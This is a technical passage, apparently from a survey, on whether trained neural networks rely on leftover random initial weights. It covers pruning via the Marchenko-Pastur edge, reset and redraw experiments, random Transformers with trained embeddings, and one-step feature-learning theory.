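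Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) build a guarantee on this idea in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*. They write W = R + S, where S is the structured part. For each training example, let L bound how much the later layers can magnify a change in any or all of this layer's outputs, where the size of a change is its largest absolute entry. Removing R then changes each class score by at most L times the largest absolute entry of Rx. If the winning class leads by more than twice that amount, the prediction stays the same. This step doesn't require R to be random.

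The argument that Rx is small relies on R being random. If R has N rows and columns of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/N, then with probability at least 1 − 1/N no entry of Rx exceeds 2√(2 ln(2N)/N) times the length of x. For N = 1,000 the factor is about 0.25, and it shrinks as the layer widens. But the length of Rx stays about equal to the length of x, because many small entries add up. A later layer that combines them with suitable weights can recover a large signal, in which case L is large and the guarantee is useless. The argument also assumes that R is independent of the surrounding layers, which is false for surviving initial weights if the other layers have adapted to them during training.

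Berlyand and colleagues suppose that the weights split into an independent random part R and a nearly low-rank part S. They call these assumptions "modeling devices" and do not assert that trained networks have this form. They fitted the Marchenko-Pastur curve to two matrices from ViT-B/16, an image classifier. The fit was close for one matrix, with 99.73% of the singular values in the bulk, and poor for the other, with 73%. They also prove that, under further assumptions, a random component of this kind vanishes at the end of training with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. This agrees with the weight-decay calculation for very long training.

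In their pruning experiments, they set a chosen share of ViT-B/16's weights to zero and briefly fine-tuned the network after each round. The unpruned network classified 85.11% of test images correctly.

| Method | 50% of weights removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Remove the part below the Marchenko-Pastur edge | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Use the edge to set each layer's budget, then restore useful weights | 83.37% | 78.01% |

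The best method, in the last row, removes the smallest weights at low sparsity and switches to the edge-based budget at higher sparsity. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the spectrum is more useful for judging how much a layer can lose than for choosing which weights to remove. Berlyand and colleagues do not claim that everything below the edge is noise. These accuracies also don't show what the removed weights were doing, since the remaining weights may have taken over their function during fine-tuning.

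### Zeroing, restoring and redrawing

Three interventions test more directly whether the network uses the leftover random part of its weights, and none requires retraining. Zeroing the residue subtracts the random part, cW₀, and so replaces W with W − cW₀. Restoring the initial values replaces W with W₀, which removes everything the layer learned. The redraw test replaces W with W − cW₀ + cW₀′, where W₀′ is a fresh sample from the distribution that produced W₀. This redraw keeps the random part the same size and leaves the rest of the weights unchanged.

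If performance survives restoring, the layer's learned update was unnecessary, given everything else in the network. That alone doesn't show whether the network needs the residue. Zeroing and redrawing together are more informative:

| Zeroing | Redrawing | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | The network does not need this residue for the performance measured |
| Harmful | Harmless | The network needs a random part of this size, but any draw will do |
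| Harmful | Harmful | Other weights have adapted to this particular draw |
| Harmless | Harmful | The inputs or later weights avoid this draw, and a new one interferes |

The third outcome doesn't prove that the residue computes something useful, because the adapted weights may merely cancel its unwanted output. Also, splitting a neuron's weights into a sum does not split its output into a sum of features.

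Redrawing also changes the weights more than zeroing does. Zeroing changes them by exactly the size of the residue, while redrawing changes them by about 1.4 times that size, because the old and new random matrices are independent. Replacing R = cW₀ with 0.5R + 0.87R′, where R′ = cW₀′ is the fresh copy, changes the weights as much as zeroing does and keeps the size of the random part constant. Several draws are needed to tell a typical result from an unlucky one. In networks that normalize their layers with stored averages, those averages need recomputing after the redraw, or the test partly measures the mismatch between the old averages and the new weights.

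Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran the best-known experiments of this type in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. They trained networks, then replaced one layer's weights at a time with either their initial values (re-initialization) or a fresh random draw (re-randomization). Re-randomization is harsher than the redraw test because it discards the layer's learned update along with W₀. But neither replacement contains the update, so comparing the two shows how much the particular draw matters.

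In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its initial values also badly reduced accuracy, but resetting the others had little effect. The upper layers hardly needed their learned updates, but the network still used their initial random values because the other layers had trained around them.

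Zhang and colleagues measured the average and largest changes in each layer's weights, but neither predicted the sharp contrast between the first layer and the rest. Wider networks tolerated restoration better, though width helped less on CIFAR-10, a harder task.

Residual networks behaved differently. Each block adds its output to a copy of its input, so information can bypass the block. Many blocks could be reset to their initial weights or given freshly drawn random ones with little effect on performance, probably because the copied input dominated. The first row of the table is the natural interpretation here, though only for one block at a time. Smaller residual networks had more sensitive blocks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

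Later work replaced the all-or-nothing reset with a partial one. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) moves a component's weights in a straight line from their initial to their final values, and scores the component by the smallest fraction of the way that keeps the performance loss within a set limit. This score still measures how much the component needs its learned update, not whether it needs the leftover random weights. In the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues, restoring one layer to its initial weights lowered performance by eight points, so a layer that barely changed in training can still need its update.

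The clearest test of the residue itself uses a network whose random layers never train. Staats and colleagues (2024) froze the first two layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier at their initial values and trained the rest. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when every layer trained. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the total from the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still scored 50%, while the one with frozen layers dropped to chance. The later layers therefore depended on fine details of the frozen layers' output, even though the frozen matrices were exactly W₀ and a spectral analysis would have classified them as pure noise.

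Retraining after a reset can hide such dependence. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that re-initializing any single layer of BERT before fine-tuning had little effect on three language tasks, except for the first layer on one task. The other layers had time to adapt to the new values during fine-tuning. That experiment measures how easily a network can replace a layer, while the redraw test measures how much the finished network relies on its existing random numbers.

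## Learned layers before and after a random layer

In the CIFAR-10 classifier with two frozen random layers, only the layers after them were trained. Separation theorems don't cover such a network because they require a linear readout, and trained neurons after a random layer violate that requirement. The theorems also require the features to be independent of the target, which they aren't when trained neurons come before a random layer.

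### Recovering the input after a random layer

Suppose that a random layer computes Wx, where W has k rows and d columns of independent Gaussian entries. If k is at least d, then with probability 1 no two inputs give the same Wx, and the formula

x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(Wx)

recovers the input exactly. Every function of x is then also a function of Wx, so a trained nonlinear continuation can in principle compute any target that it could have computed from x itself.

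One trained neuron applied to Wx can compute the hard ReLU neuron of Theorem 4.1. It computes max(0, v·Wx + b\*), and choosing v = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w\* makes v·Wx equal to w\*·x. This does not contradict the theorem, because v depends on W and the theorem's functions fᵢ may not.

The number of rows affects how accurately x can be recovered from Wx in practice. With k = 4d, the largest singular value of W is about three times the smallest, so the recovery is stable. A square W with 1,000 rows is also invertible, but its largest singular value is typically several thousand times its smallest, so recovery can greatly amplify small errors in Wx. With fewer than d rows, Wx loses the part of x perpendicular to the rows of W. For Gaussian inputs, that part is independent of Wx, so later layers cannot recover any of it. If k = d/2, no later layer can predict more than about half of the mean square of w\*·x,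 so the limit in Proposition 4.1 still holds whatever trained layers follow, unless the input can also bypass the random layer.

A ReLU after W discards the negative entries, so recovering x takes more neurons. Each active neuron gives one linear equation for x, and d such equations determine it. With 100 inputs and 300 random ReLU neurons without biases, about 150 neurons are active for a given input, and the chance that fewer than 100 are active is below one in a million.

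A random layer that is invertible need not block the computation, but invertibility doesn't guarantee that the layer helps or that gradient descent can find later layers that complete the computation.

### What gradient descent can do with frozen features

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, address the question of training. Their network computes

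f(x) = (1/m₁) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ), with h(x) = σ(Vx),

where σ is an activation function and V is a random matrix with m₂ rows that stays frozen throughout. Training has two stages:

1. The wᵢ start at zero and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random. One gradient step turns every wᵢ into plus or minus the same vector, which weights each random feature by its average product with the target on the training data. All m₁ neurons now receive the same learned number φ(x), up to sign.
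2. The algorithm redraws the biases at random and trains only the aᵢ on fresh data. This is a random-feature model, but its input is the single number φ(x).

Random features work well in the second stage because randomly shifted ReLUs can easily build a smooth function of one number.

When σ leaves its input unchanged, h(x) is Vx, as in the invertibility argument. Take Gaussian inputs and a target g(w\*·x), where g is smooth and has a nonzero average slope. Then φ(x) is nearly proportional to w\*·x, and Nichani and colleagues prove that about d training examples suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kernel methods need about dᵖ examples when g is a polynomial of degree p. Gradient descent can therefore find the direction w\* even though the input is available only through a random matrix.

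With a nonlinear σ, the frozen layer also lets the network learn quantities such as xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. For one target of the form ReLU(xᵀAx) minus a constant, with inputs uniform on a sphere, about d^(13/6) random neurons and d^(2/3) trained ones achieve an error that shrinks like d^(−1/6) when data are plentiful. A two-layer network can match this only if its width or largest weight grows faster than any power of d, even when all its weights are trained. A network with a frozen layer can therefore outperform every two-layer network of practical size, including random-feature models with a single layer of neurons. But this advantage is asymptotic, and at d = 1,000, d^(−1/6) is still about 0.32 before any constant factor.

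The benefit also depends on what follows the frozen layer. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, feed the outputs of a layer of random on/off neurons into two simplified versions of a trained network. One keeps only the linear effect of changes in the trained weights, as in lazy training, and the other keeps only the quadratic effect. They first rescale the random features for the quadratic version so that they vary equally in every direction. The rescaling uses unlabelled inputs, so it adapts the features to the data but not to the target.

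A low-rank polynomial here is a sum of a few terms that each depend on one direction. If it has degree p and there are d inputs, the quadratic version can learn it from about d^⌈p/2⌉ examples, where ⌈p/2⌉ is p/2 rounded up. The best guarantee that Chen and colleagues cite for the same model on raw inputs is about d^(p−1). With 100 inputs and degree 4, these bounds are 10,000 and a million examples, ignoring constant factors. The first is lower because the random features combine into polynomials of half the degree, which the trained layer multiplies together. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the raw-input model needs a million examples.

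In the linear version, the random layer gives no such gain. At infinite width, the model does hardly better than always outputting zero on targets made only of terms of degree p or higher if it has appreciably fewer than dᵖ examples. Without the random layer, on the order of dᵖ examples are already enough. Depth alone therefore doesn't remove the limits on random features. If the network after the random layer stays lazy, its output is still linear in the trained weights.

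### Learned layers before a random layer

The order can also be reversed. In the extreme case, the earlier layers already compute the target g(x) and send it to the random layer along a single direction. Random neuron i then receives cᵢg(x), where cᵢ is the neuron's weight along that direction. One neuron with positive cᵢ and another with negative cⱼ are enough to pass on the number exactly:

ReLU(cᵢg)/cᵢ − ReLU(cⱼg)/|cⱼ| = g.

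Ten random neurons have a 99.8% chance of including both positive and negative weights cᵢ. A linear readout after this random layer can then produce any function that the earlier layers can compute. The separation theorems don't apply because the features ReLU(cᵢg(x)) depend on the target through g.

Here the random layer only carries the signal from the learned layer before it to the readout. Deleting it would destroy the network's performance, and redrawing its weights could too, because the readout contains the particular values of cᵢ and cⱼ. Neither result would mean that the random weights had computed the target. The second training stage in Nichani and colleagues is a less extreme case, since the random neurons there receive a useful number and the readout still has to build a function of it.

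### Random transformers with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much trained input and output layers can achieve around a frozen network. They used Transformers whose intermediate layers kept their random initial weights. A Transformer looks up a vector for each token (a word, digit or other symbol) in an embedding table and adds a second vector for the token's position. After the intermediate layers, a linear layer called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and the unembedding.

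Their four main tasks were:

- adding two integers modulo 199;
- finding the value attached to a given marker in a list of up to 30 marker-value pairs (the needle-in-a-haystack task);
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

All the networks had two intermediate layers. At width 1,024, the trained embeddings and unembedding made up 0.4% to 2.4% of the parameters. The table shows median test accuracy over ten random starts.

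| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

The wide random networks solved every task and the narrow ones solved none, but a fully trained narrow network of the same width solved parentheses and nearly solved modular addition. Zhong and Andreas attribute the wide fully trained network's 92.3% accuracy to poorly chosen training settings.

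They then trained fewer parts of the wide random network. When they trained only the unembedding, the network had fixed random features and a trained linear readout, which is the setting closest to the separation theorems.

| Task | Unembedding only | Token embeddings and unembedding | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Modular addition, test pairs | 0.4% | 100% | 1.2% |
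| Needle in a haystack | 17.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 48.5% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

With only a trained readout, the network learned almost half of the modular additions in its training set but did no better than guessing on new ones. Training the token embeddings as well brought test accuracy to 100%. On the other three tasks, trained embeddings were enough even with a random unembedding, so training mattered most before the random layers.

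Some tasks require more of those layers than others. As a baseline, Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a running sum of the earlier tokens. This network scored 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition, about the same as the random network with only a trained unembedding. The baseline scored 97.3% on parentheses, so high accuracy on that task is weak evidence of a sophisticated computation.

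Zhong and Andreas conclude that a random Transformer can already perform these computations on some of its possible internal states, and that training finds an encoding that produces those states. On modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as in fully trained networks. On the needle task, one attention head linked each value to the marker before it, and a head in the next layer linked the query to the right value. Fully trained Transformers also use this pair of heads, known as an induction head. Training chooses the encoding based on the frozen weights, but Theorem 4.1 does not allow the functions fᵢ to be chosen this way.

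### Low-dimensional subspaces

These states occupy few dimensions. On modular addition, the ten directions of greatest variation accounted for 44.7% of the variance after the second layer of the random network, compared with 13.8% in the fully trained one. The ten most variable individual neurons accounted for only 2.9%, so the computation was spread across many neurons. Zhong and Andreas also constructed solutions by hand. Their solution for modular addition uses three copies of a two-dimensional algorithm, so the task needs at most six dimensions.

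Fully trained networks can also concentrate variance in a few directions. On the needle task, the top ten directions after the first layer held 83.5% of the variance in the fully trained network and 30.0% in the random one. On memorization and language modelling, the random network was generally more concentrated.

Zhong and Andreas tested how many dimensions a random network can handle by training its embeddings and unembedding to imitate another random Transformer. The target had three layers and processed sequences of 40 random tokens. They enlarged its initial weights to make its behaviour vary more between inputs. The imitation error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Random networks 512 neurons wide could imitate only much narrower or shallower targets. Fully trained networks did much better.

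There was a similar gap in language modelling. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a random network of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 under full training. It performed about as well as a fully trained network of width 32, which has only 0.7 million parameters. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical and on topic but often made little sense. Increasing the number of frozen layers from two to four increased the loss.

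### Which parts of a Transformer can stay random

Later experiments freeze one part of the network at a time. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared a standard Transformer with three variants. Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random initial weights, and Frozen-MLP does the same with the feedforward layers. MixiT replaces attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that does not depend on the input. The table gives each model's loss on language modelling, where lower is better.

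| Test | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Loss on Wikitext | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Frozen-QK formed induction heads because its attention still depends on the token vectors, and trained layers can adjust those vectors so that the random matrices produce the right attention pattern. In MixiT, the other layers cannot learn to change which positions exchange information. Random weights with adjustable inputs are therefore far less restrictive than a random operation that ignores its inputs. Frozen-QK still performed worse than the standard model. Its loss on FineWeb-Edu was 0.11 higher, which makes its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, about 12% higher. On Wikitext, its perplexity was about 34% higher.

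Dong and colleagues study a single layer whose query and key matrices are frozen and whose values and feedforward part are trained. They prove that, for bounded inputs, this layer can approximate any continuous function of a sequence in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. Like the invertibility argument, this theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

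Accuracy can fall when many random layers are stacked. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and unembedding on decimal addition, accuracy was 100% with two frozen random layers, 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with sixteen. MixiT, which has trained feedforward layers and scales its mixing to keep signals stable, stayed at 100%. In the deep random networks, the vectors for different tokens became increasingly alike, a problem known as rank collapse. Their average covariance rose from 0.002 at two layers to 0.054 at 32. Even a mathematically invertible stack of layers can push different inputs so close together that later layers can't easily separate them.

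Dong and colleagues propose that rank collapse is why random Transformers work in few dimensions. This explanation fits the failure of deep random networks, and perhaps also the finding that language modelling is worse with four layers than with two. It is less convincing for the four algorithmic tasks, because Zhong and Andreas ran those on two-layer networks, where Dong and colleagues found little collapse.

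Frozen layers can also work much better with learned weights than with random ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from the pretrained language model Gemma 4 31B with a frozen random Transformer of the same width. On copying and addition, the random version's training loss fell but levelled off higher than that of the Gemma layers. On a third task, its loss stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps. The comparison used only two random draws, but it shows that having learned layers before and after a frozen network doesn't make all frozen networks equally useful.

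### Scaling, shifting and removing random weights

Training can also change the inner layers of a random network by adjusting very few numbers. Batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers, first shifts and scales each channel (a feature computed at every position in the image) to a fixed mean and spread, then multiplies the result by a trained number γ and adds another, β. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only these two numbers per channel and froze everything else at its random initial value.

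A 110-layer residual network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way with less than 0.5% of its parameters trainable, compared with 93.3% under full training. With 866 layers, accuracy rose to 82%. Training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead gave accuracy 17 to 21 percentage points lower. Training also switched off many random features. Between a quarter and a third of the γ values were almost exactly zero, and setting them to zero did not change accuracy.

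The sharpest contrast with a random-feature model comes from ImageNet. In a 200-layer network, Frankle and colleagues obtained a top-5 accuracy of 2.7% by training only the output layer, 32% by training only γ and β, and 57% by training both. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000. Training only γ and β, which adjust the signal between random layers, gave much higher accuracy than training only the linear output layer, even though the output layer has more than ten times as many parameters. Training the full network gave higher accuracy still.

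There is a theoretical counterpart. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove that scales and shifts can turn a sufficiently large random ReLU network into an exact copy of any given ReLU network on bounded inputs. To copy one layer of width d, they use a random d² × d matrix W₁ followed by a random d × d² matrix W₂, with d² adjustable scales γⱼ between them. If the shifts keep all the ReLUs switched on, the pair acts, apart from a constant, as the matrix

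W₂ΓW₁ = Σⱼ γⱼcⱼrⱼᵀ,

where Γ has the scales on its diagonal, cⱼ is column j of W₂ and rⱼᵀ is row j of W₁. With probability 1, the d² random matrices cⱼrⱼᵀ are linearly independent, so some choice of scales produces any d × d matrix exactly.

For d = 100, the construction of Giannou and colleagues copies a layer of 10,000 weights using 2 million frozen weights and 10,000 trained scales, one for each weight in the original. The random matrices provide the building blocks, but the trained part needs about as many numbers as the layer it copies.

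Pruning adapts a random network by removing some weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) developed a method for image classifiers that gives each random weight a trainable score, keeps the weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to translation. It reused one random layer throughout the Transformer, with a different learned mask each time to select which weights to keep. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, for networks that keep half of the random weights.

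| Network | German to English (IWSLT14) | English to German (WMT14) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned random, including the embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Pruned random, with pretrained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same at twice the width | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Fully trained, standard width | 34.66 | 27.51 |

The fully trained network still scored higher, but only by about half a point on the smaller German-to-English dataset. Shen and colleagues got their worst results when the masks kept nearly all the weights or nearly none. There are close to 2ᴺ ways to keep half of N random weights, so a mask can hold nearly one bit of learned information per weight. The surviving weights keep their initial values, but the features are no longer independent of the target because training determined which weights survived.

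### Facts have to be stored in trained parameters

Adding learned layers before and after a random layer still leaves one limit, on how much arbitrary information the network can store. Random weights drawn before the facts are chosen contain no information about them, so the trained parameters have to supply it. If the trained parameters can take at most 2ᴮ distinguishable settings, then for a given draw of the random weights the network can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions, so it can't reliably store more than about B bits of arbitrary facts. This holds however many layers surround the random part and however nonlinear they are.

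Zhong and Andreas measured storage with a table of 262,144 facts. Each fact assigns a random value from 1 to 512 to a pair of keys, so the whole table contains about 2.36 million bits. They trained Transformers of width 128 with two layers:

| Network | Facts recalled | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.5% | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Random, with trained embeddings and unembedding | 4.5% | 262,784 | 0.41 |

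The random network's smaller number of trainable parameters explains only part of the gap. At 2.88 bits per parameter, it would have held about 32% of the facts. One likely reason for the rest is that each fact belongs to a pair of keys but each embedding belongs to only one, so the frozen layers have to combine the keys, and training can't freely adjust how they do it.

The counting limit rules nothing out in this experiment, because the 262,784 trainable parameters, at 32 bits each, can hold more than three times the bits needed to describe the whole table. The theorem still guarantees that the facts are in the trained parameters, but the poor recall is an empirical finding about how efficiently training can use those parameters.

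Dong and colleagues ran a similar test and found that recall depends on which layers stay random. Their fully trained Transformer recalled every fact and stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter. Freezing the query and key matrices reduced recall to 69% and storage to 2.25 bits per trainable parameter. Freezing the feedforward layers reduced recall to 19% and storage to 1.13 bits.

Information can also enter a random network through its prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) considers a fully random Transformer with one attention layer and a soft prompt, a sequence of freely chosen vectors instead of words. With probability 1, some prompt makes the network reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts by averaging the values at stored points, with more weight on nearby points. The prompt needs one vector per stored point, so it grows with the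 dataset while the random weights stay the same.

A network can store facts in its trained parameters and still need its random weights to read them. In the random network of Zhong and Andreas, everything memorized about the table is in the embeddings and unembedding, but those were trained to work with one particular set of frozen layers. Redrawing the frozen layers could therefore lose the facts, even though the trained parameters would stay the same.

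## Random and learned weights inside the same neuron

Ordinary training leaves no layer wholly random. Each neuron's weight vector is a sum w₀ + δ, where w₀ is what remains of its initial weights and δ is its row of the learned update D. The neuron adds w₀·x and δ·x before it applies its activation, and in general

ReLU(w₀·x + δ·x) ≠ ReLU(w₀·x) + ReLU(δ·x).

If w₀·x = −2 and δ·x = 3, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3. The two sides agree only when w₀·x and δ·x have the same sign or one of them is zero. Separation theorems limit weighted sums of random features such as ReLU(w₀·x), but the output of this layer contains no such term. The residue is therefore not a set of features in the theorems' sense, and finding its effect takes a separate calculation.

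### The random part as an offset

Suppose many neurons have learned the same direction v with the same strength c, so that neuron i has weights w₀ᵢ + cv. For a given input x, they all receive the same learned signal z = c(v·x), and each adds its own offset w₀ᵢ·x. If the entries of W₀ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, the offsets are Gaussian across the neurons, with mean 0 and standard deviation s = |x|/√d (s no longer stands for the activation). For standard Gaussian inputs, s is close to 1.

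A neuron is on when its offset exceeds −z, which happens with probability Φ(z/s), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The signal z therefore contributes zΦ(z/s) to the average output. The offsets contribute sφ(z/s), where φ is the height of the bell curve, because the neurons that are on tend to have positive offsets. The average over neurons is

zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s).

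With s = 1 and z = 1, this is 1 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, slightly more than ReLU(1) = 1. At z = 0 it is 0.399 instead of 0. Far from zero the two curves nearly coincide, so the random part rounds off the corner of the ReLU.

If the readout gives these neurons equal weights, the particular random draw hardly matters. With 1,000 neurons, their average output at z = 0 varies by about 0.02 from one draw to another, but zeroing W₀ lowers it from 0.399 to 0.

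The offsets let a readout produce more functions when the neurons have learned v with different strengths. Without offsets or biases, every neuron computes a multiple of ReLU(v·x) or ReLU(−v·x), so the readout can only produce functions with a single corner at zero. With offsets, the readout can combine curves of different shapes from neurons of different strengths. For example, adding the average outputs of neurons with strengths 0.5 and −0.5 and subtracting a constant gives roughly 0.1(v·x)² for moderate inputs, while the same neurons without offsets would give the V-shaped function 0.5|v·x|. The random weights let the layer compute curved functions of the learned direction, even though they carry no information about the target here.

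The readout can also use the values in w₀ᵢ themselves. Suppose that it weights each neuron in proportion to q·w₀ᵢ, for some fixed direction q. Integration by parts shows that the average output is then proportional to

(q·x)Φ(z/s).

The layer now computes a linear function of the input, which the learned signal switches on and off. With s = 1, the switch passes 98% of q·x at z = 2 and 2% at z = −2. Zeroing W₀ removes this output. Redrawing W₀ also removes it, because the readout weights don't match the new random values.

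The limits on random features still apply in directions along which training has not changed the weights. At any fixed value of z, the layer consists of random neurons with a bias of z acting on the rest of the input. If v and z carry no information about some other direction w\*, a function of w\*·x that is hard for an ordinary random-feature model is just as hard for these neurons. This argument also requires that v not depend on W₀, which is approximately true after one large gradient step.

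### One large gradient step

A series of papers analyses two-layer networks whose first layer takes a single large step. In the procedure that Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied, the readout weights stay at their random initial values during that step. Training then freezes the first layer and fits the readout. The width N, the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, write the new weights as

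W₁ = W₀ + c₁ηa₀β̂ᵀ + Δ.

Here η is the step size, a₀ holds the initial readout weights, c₁ is a constant that depends on the activation, and Δ is a remainder that becomes negligible in large networks. The vector β̂ is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every neuron therefore learns the same direction β̂, with a strength proportional to its initial readout weight.

The learned direction can dominate the spectrum even when the random part dominates the input to nearly every neuron. For example, if N = 10,000 and η = N^(1/4) = 10, then, ignoring constant factors, the learned term has a singular value of about 10, well outside the random bulk. But each readout weight is only about 0.01, so the learned part of a neuron's input is about 0.1, while its random offset is about 1.

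A readout that combines all N neurons can still recover the learned signal. With step size η = N^α, the learned part of a neuron's input is about N^(α−1/2), and its ℓth power contributes about N^(ℓ(α−1/2)) to the neuron's output. Combining the neurons multiplies this by √N, so a rough count suggests that the ℓth power stands out from the random variation once α reaches (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ). Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, proved that the training and test errors change abruptly at these values. With a constant step size, the network learns only the linear part of the target. The square of β̂·x becomes available at α = 1/4 and the cube at α = 1/3.

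When the number of examples is proportional to the number of input dimensions, a random-feature model learns only the linear part of the target. The step lets the model also learn nonlinear functions of one direction, but in other directions it still learns only the linear part. For example, suppose the target is t + t² + (p·x)(q·x), where t is the input's component along that direction, and p and q are perpendicular to it and to each other. Random features can learn t, and one step with α between 1/4 and 1/3 adds an approximation to t², but the model still cannot learn (p·x)(q·x).

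The step can also fail to find the right direction. Because β̂ is an average of inputs weighted by their labels, it detects only linear correlations. The function t³ − 3t has no correlation with any linear function of Gaussian inputs, so β̂ doesn't point towards t. The function's information exponent, the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with it, is 3. Moniri and Hassani report that Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) that one step needs on the order of dᵏ examples when inputs have d dimensions and the exponent is k. For 1,000 dimensions and an exponent of 3, that is a billion examples, ignoring constant factors.

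With more data, a gradient step can learn several directions. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) considers polynomials of degree p that depend on only r directions. Its guarantee uses on the order of d² examples and a width that grows like rᵖ and doesn't depend on d, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 inputs and p = 4, d² is 10,000, while kernel methods need dᵖ examples, or 100 million. The comparison again ignores constant factors, and it assumes the target has few relevant directions.

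### A second step

Moniri and Hassani extend the theory to a second step on the first layer. With step sizes N^α₁ and N^α₂, the second step adds at most α₂/(1/2 − α₁) new directions, rounded down. The degree of the activation also limits this number. The weights are still W₀ plus a few learned terms and a negligible remainder.

The new directions depend on whether the second step reuses the first step's examples. Moniri and Hassani simulated the target t³ − 3t with 14,000 inputs, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples. The second-largest singular direction of the weights aligned with the target when both steps used the same examples, but neither learned direction did when the second step used fresh ones. They prove that, in this setting, two steps on separate batches never find a direction with an information exponent above 1. The limit on one step therefore comes partly from how the training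 procedure uses its data.

At α₁ = 1/2, just outside the range of these theorems, the remainder Δ is no longer small compared with W₀. It behaves like independent noise, so even a single step can add to the random-looking bulk.

The single learned direction also depends on the inputs being isotropic. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that two directions usually approximate the gradient better than one when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In networks without nonlinear activations, *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that one gradient step adds a target-aligned direction to the features of every layer, with a larger effect in later layers.

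Initial weights can also be needed for training but not afterwards. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study parities of k inputs out of D. In their model of training, each gradient is measured with an error of up to τ, and the weights stay unchanged if every measurement is zero. A handful of neurons can represent a known parity, but detecting an unknown one requires an initial layer with on the order of D^(k−1)τ² sufficiently different neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors and differences of sign between weights. With D = 100, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 100. Once training has found the three relevant inputs, the network may no longer need most of that variety, even if the random weights are still there.

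### A separation under every input distribution

The one-step theory assumes Gaussian inputs, and earlier proofs that trained networks outperform fixed features also assumed a particular input distribution. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether the advantage disappears when the network must learn under every distribution. They framed the question in terms of the dimension complexity of a class of yes/no functions, which is the smallest number of fixed features such that every function in the class is exactly the sign of some weighted sum of them. The features need not be random and can be chosen to suit the class, but not the individual function.

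Parities have exponential dimension complexity, yet Gaussian elimination learns them quickly, and a peculiar network can simulate Gaussian elimination during training. Learning with few examples therefore wouldn't settle the question, so Feldman and colleagues asked about natural networks trained by gradient descent and about statistical-query algorithms, which never see individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and label and receives that function's average to within a stated tolerance.

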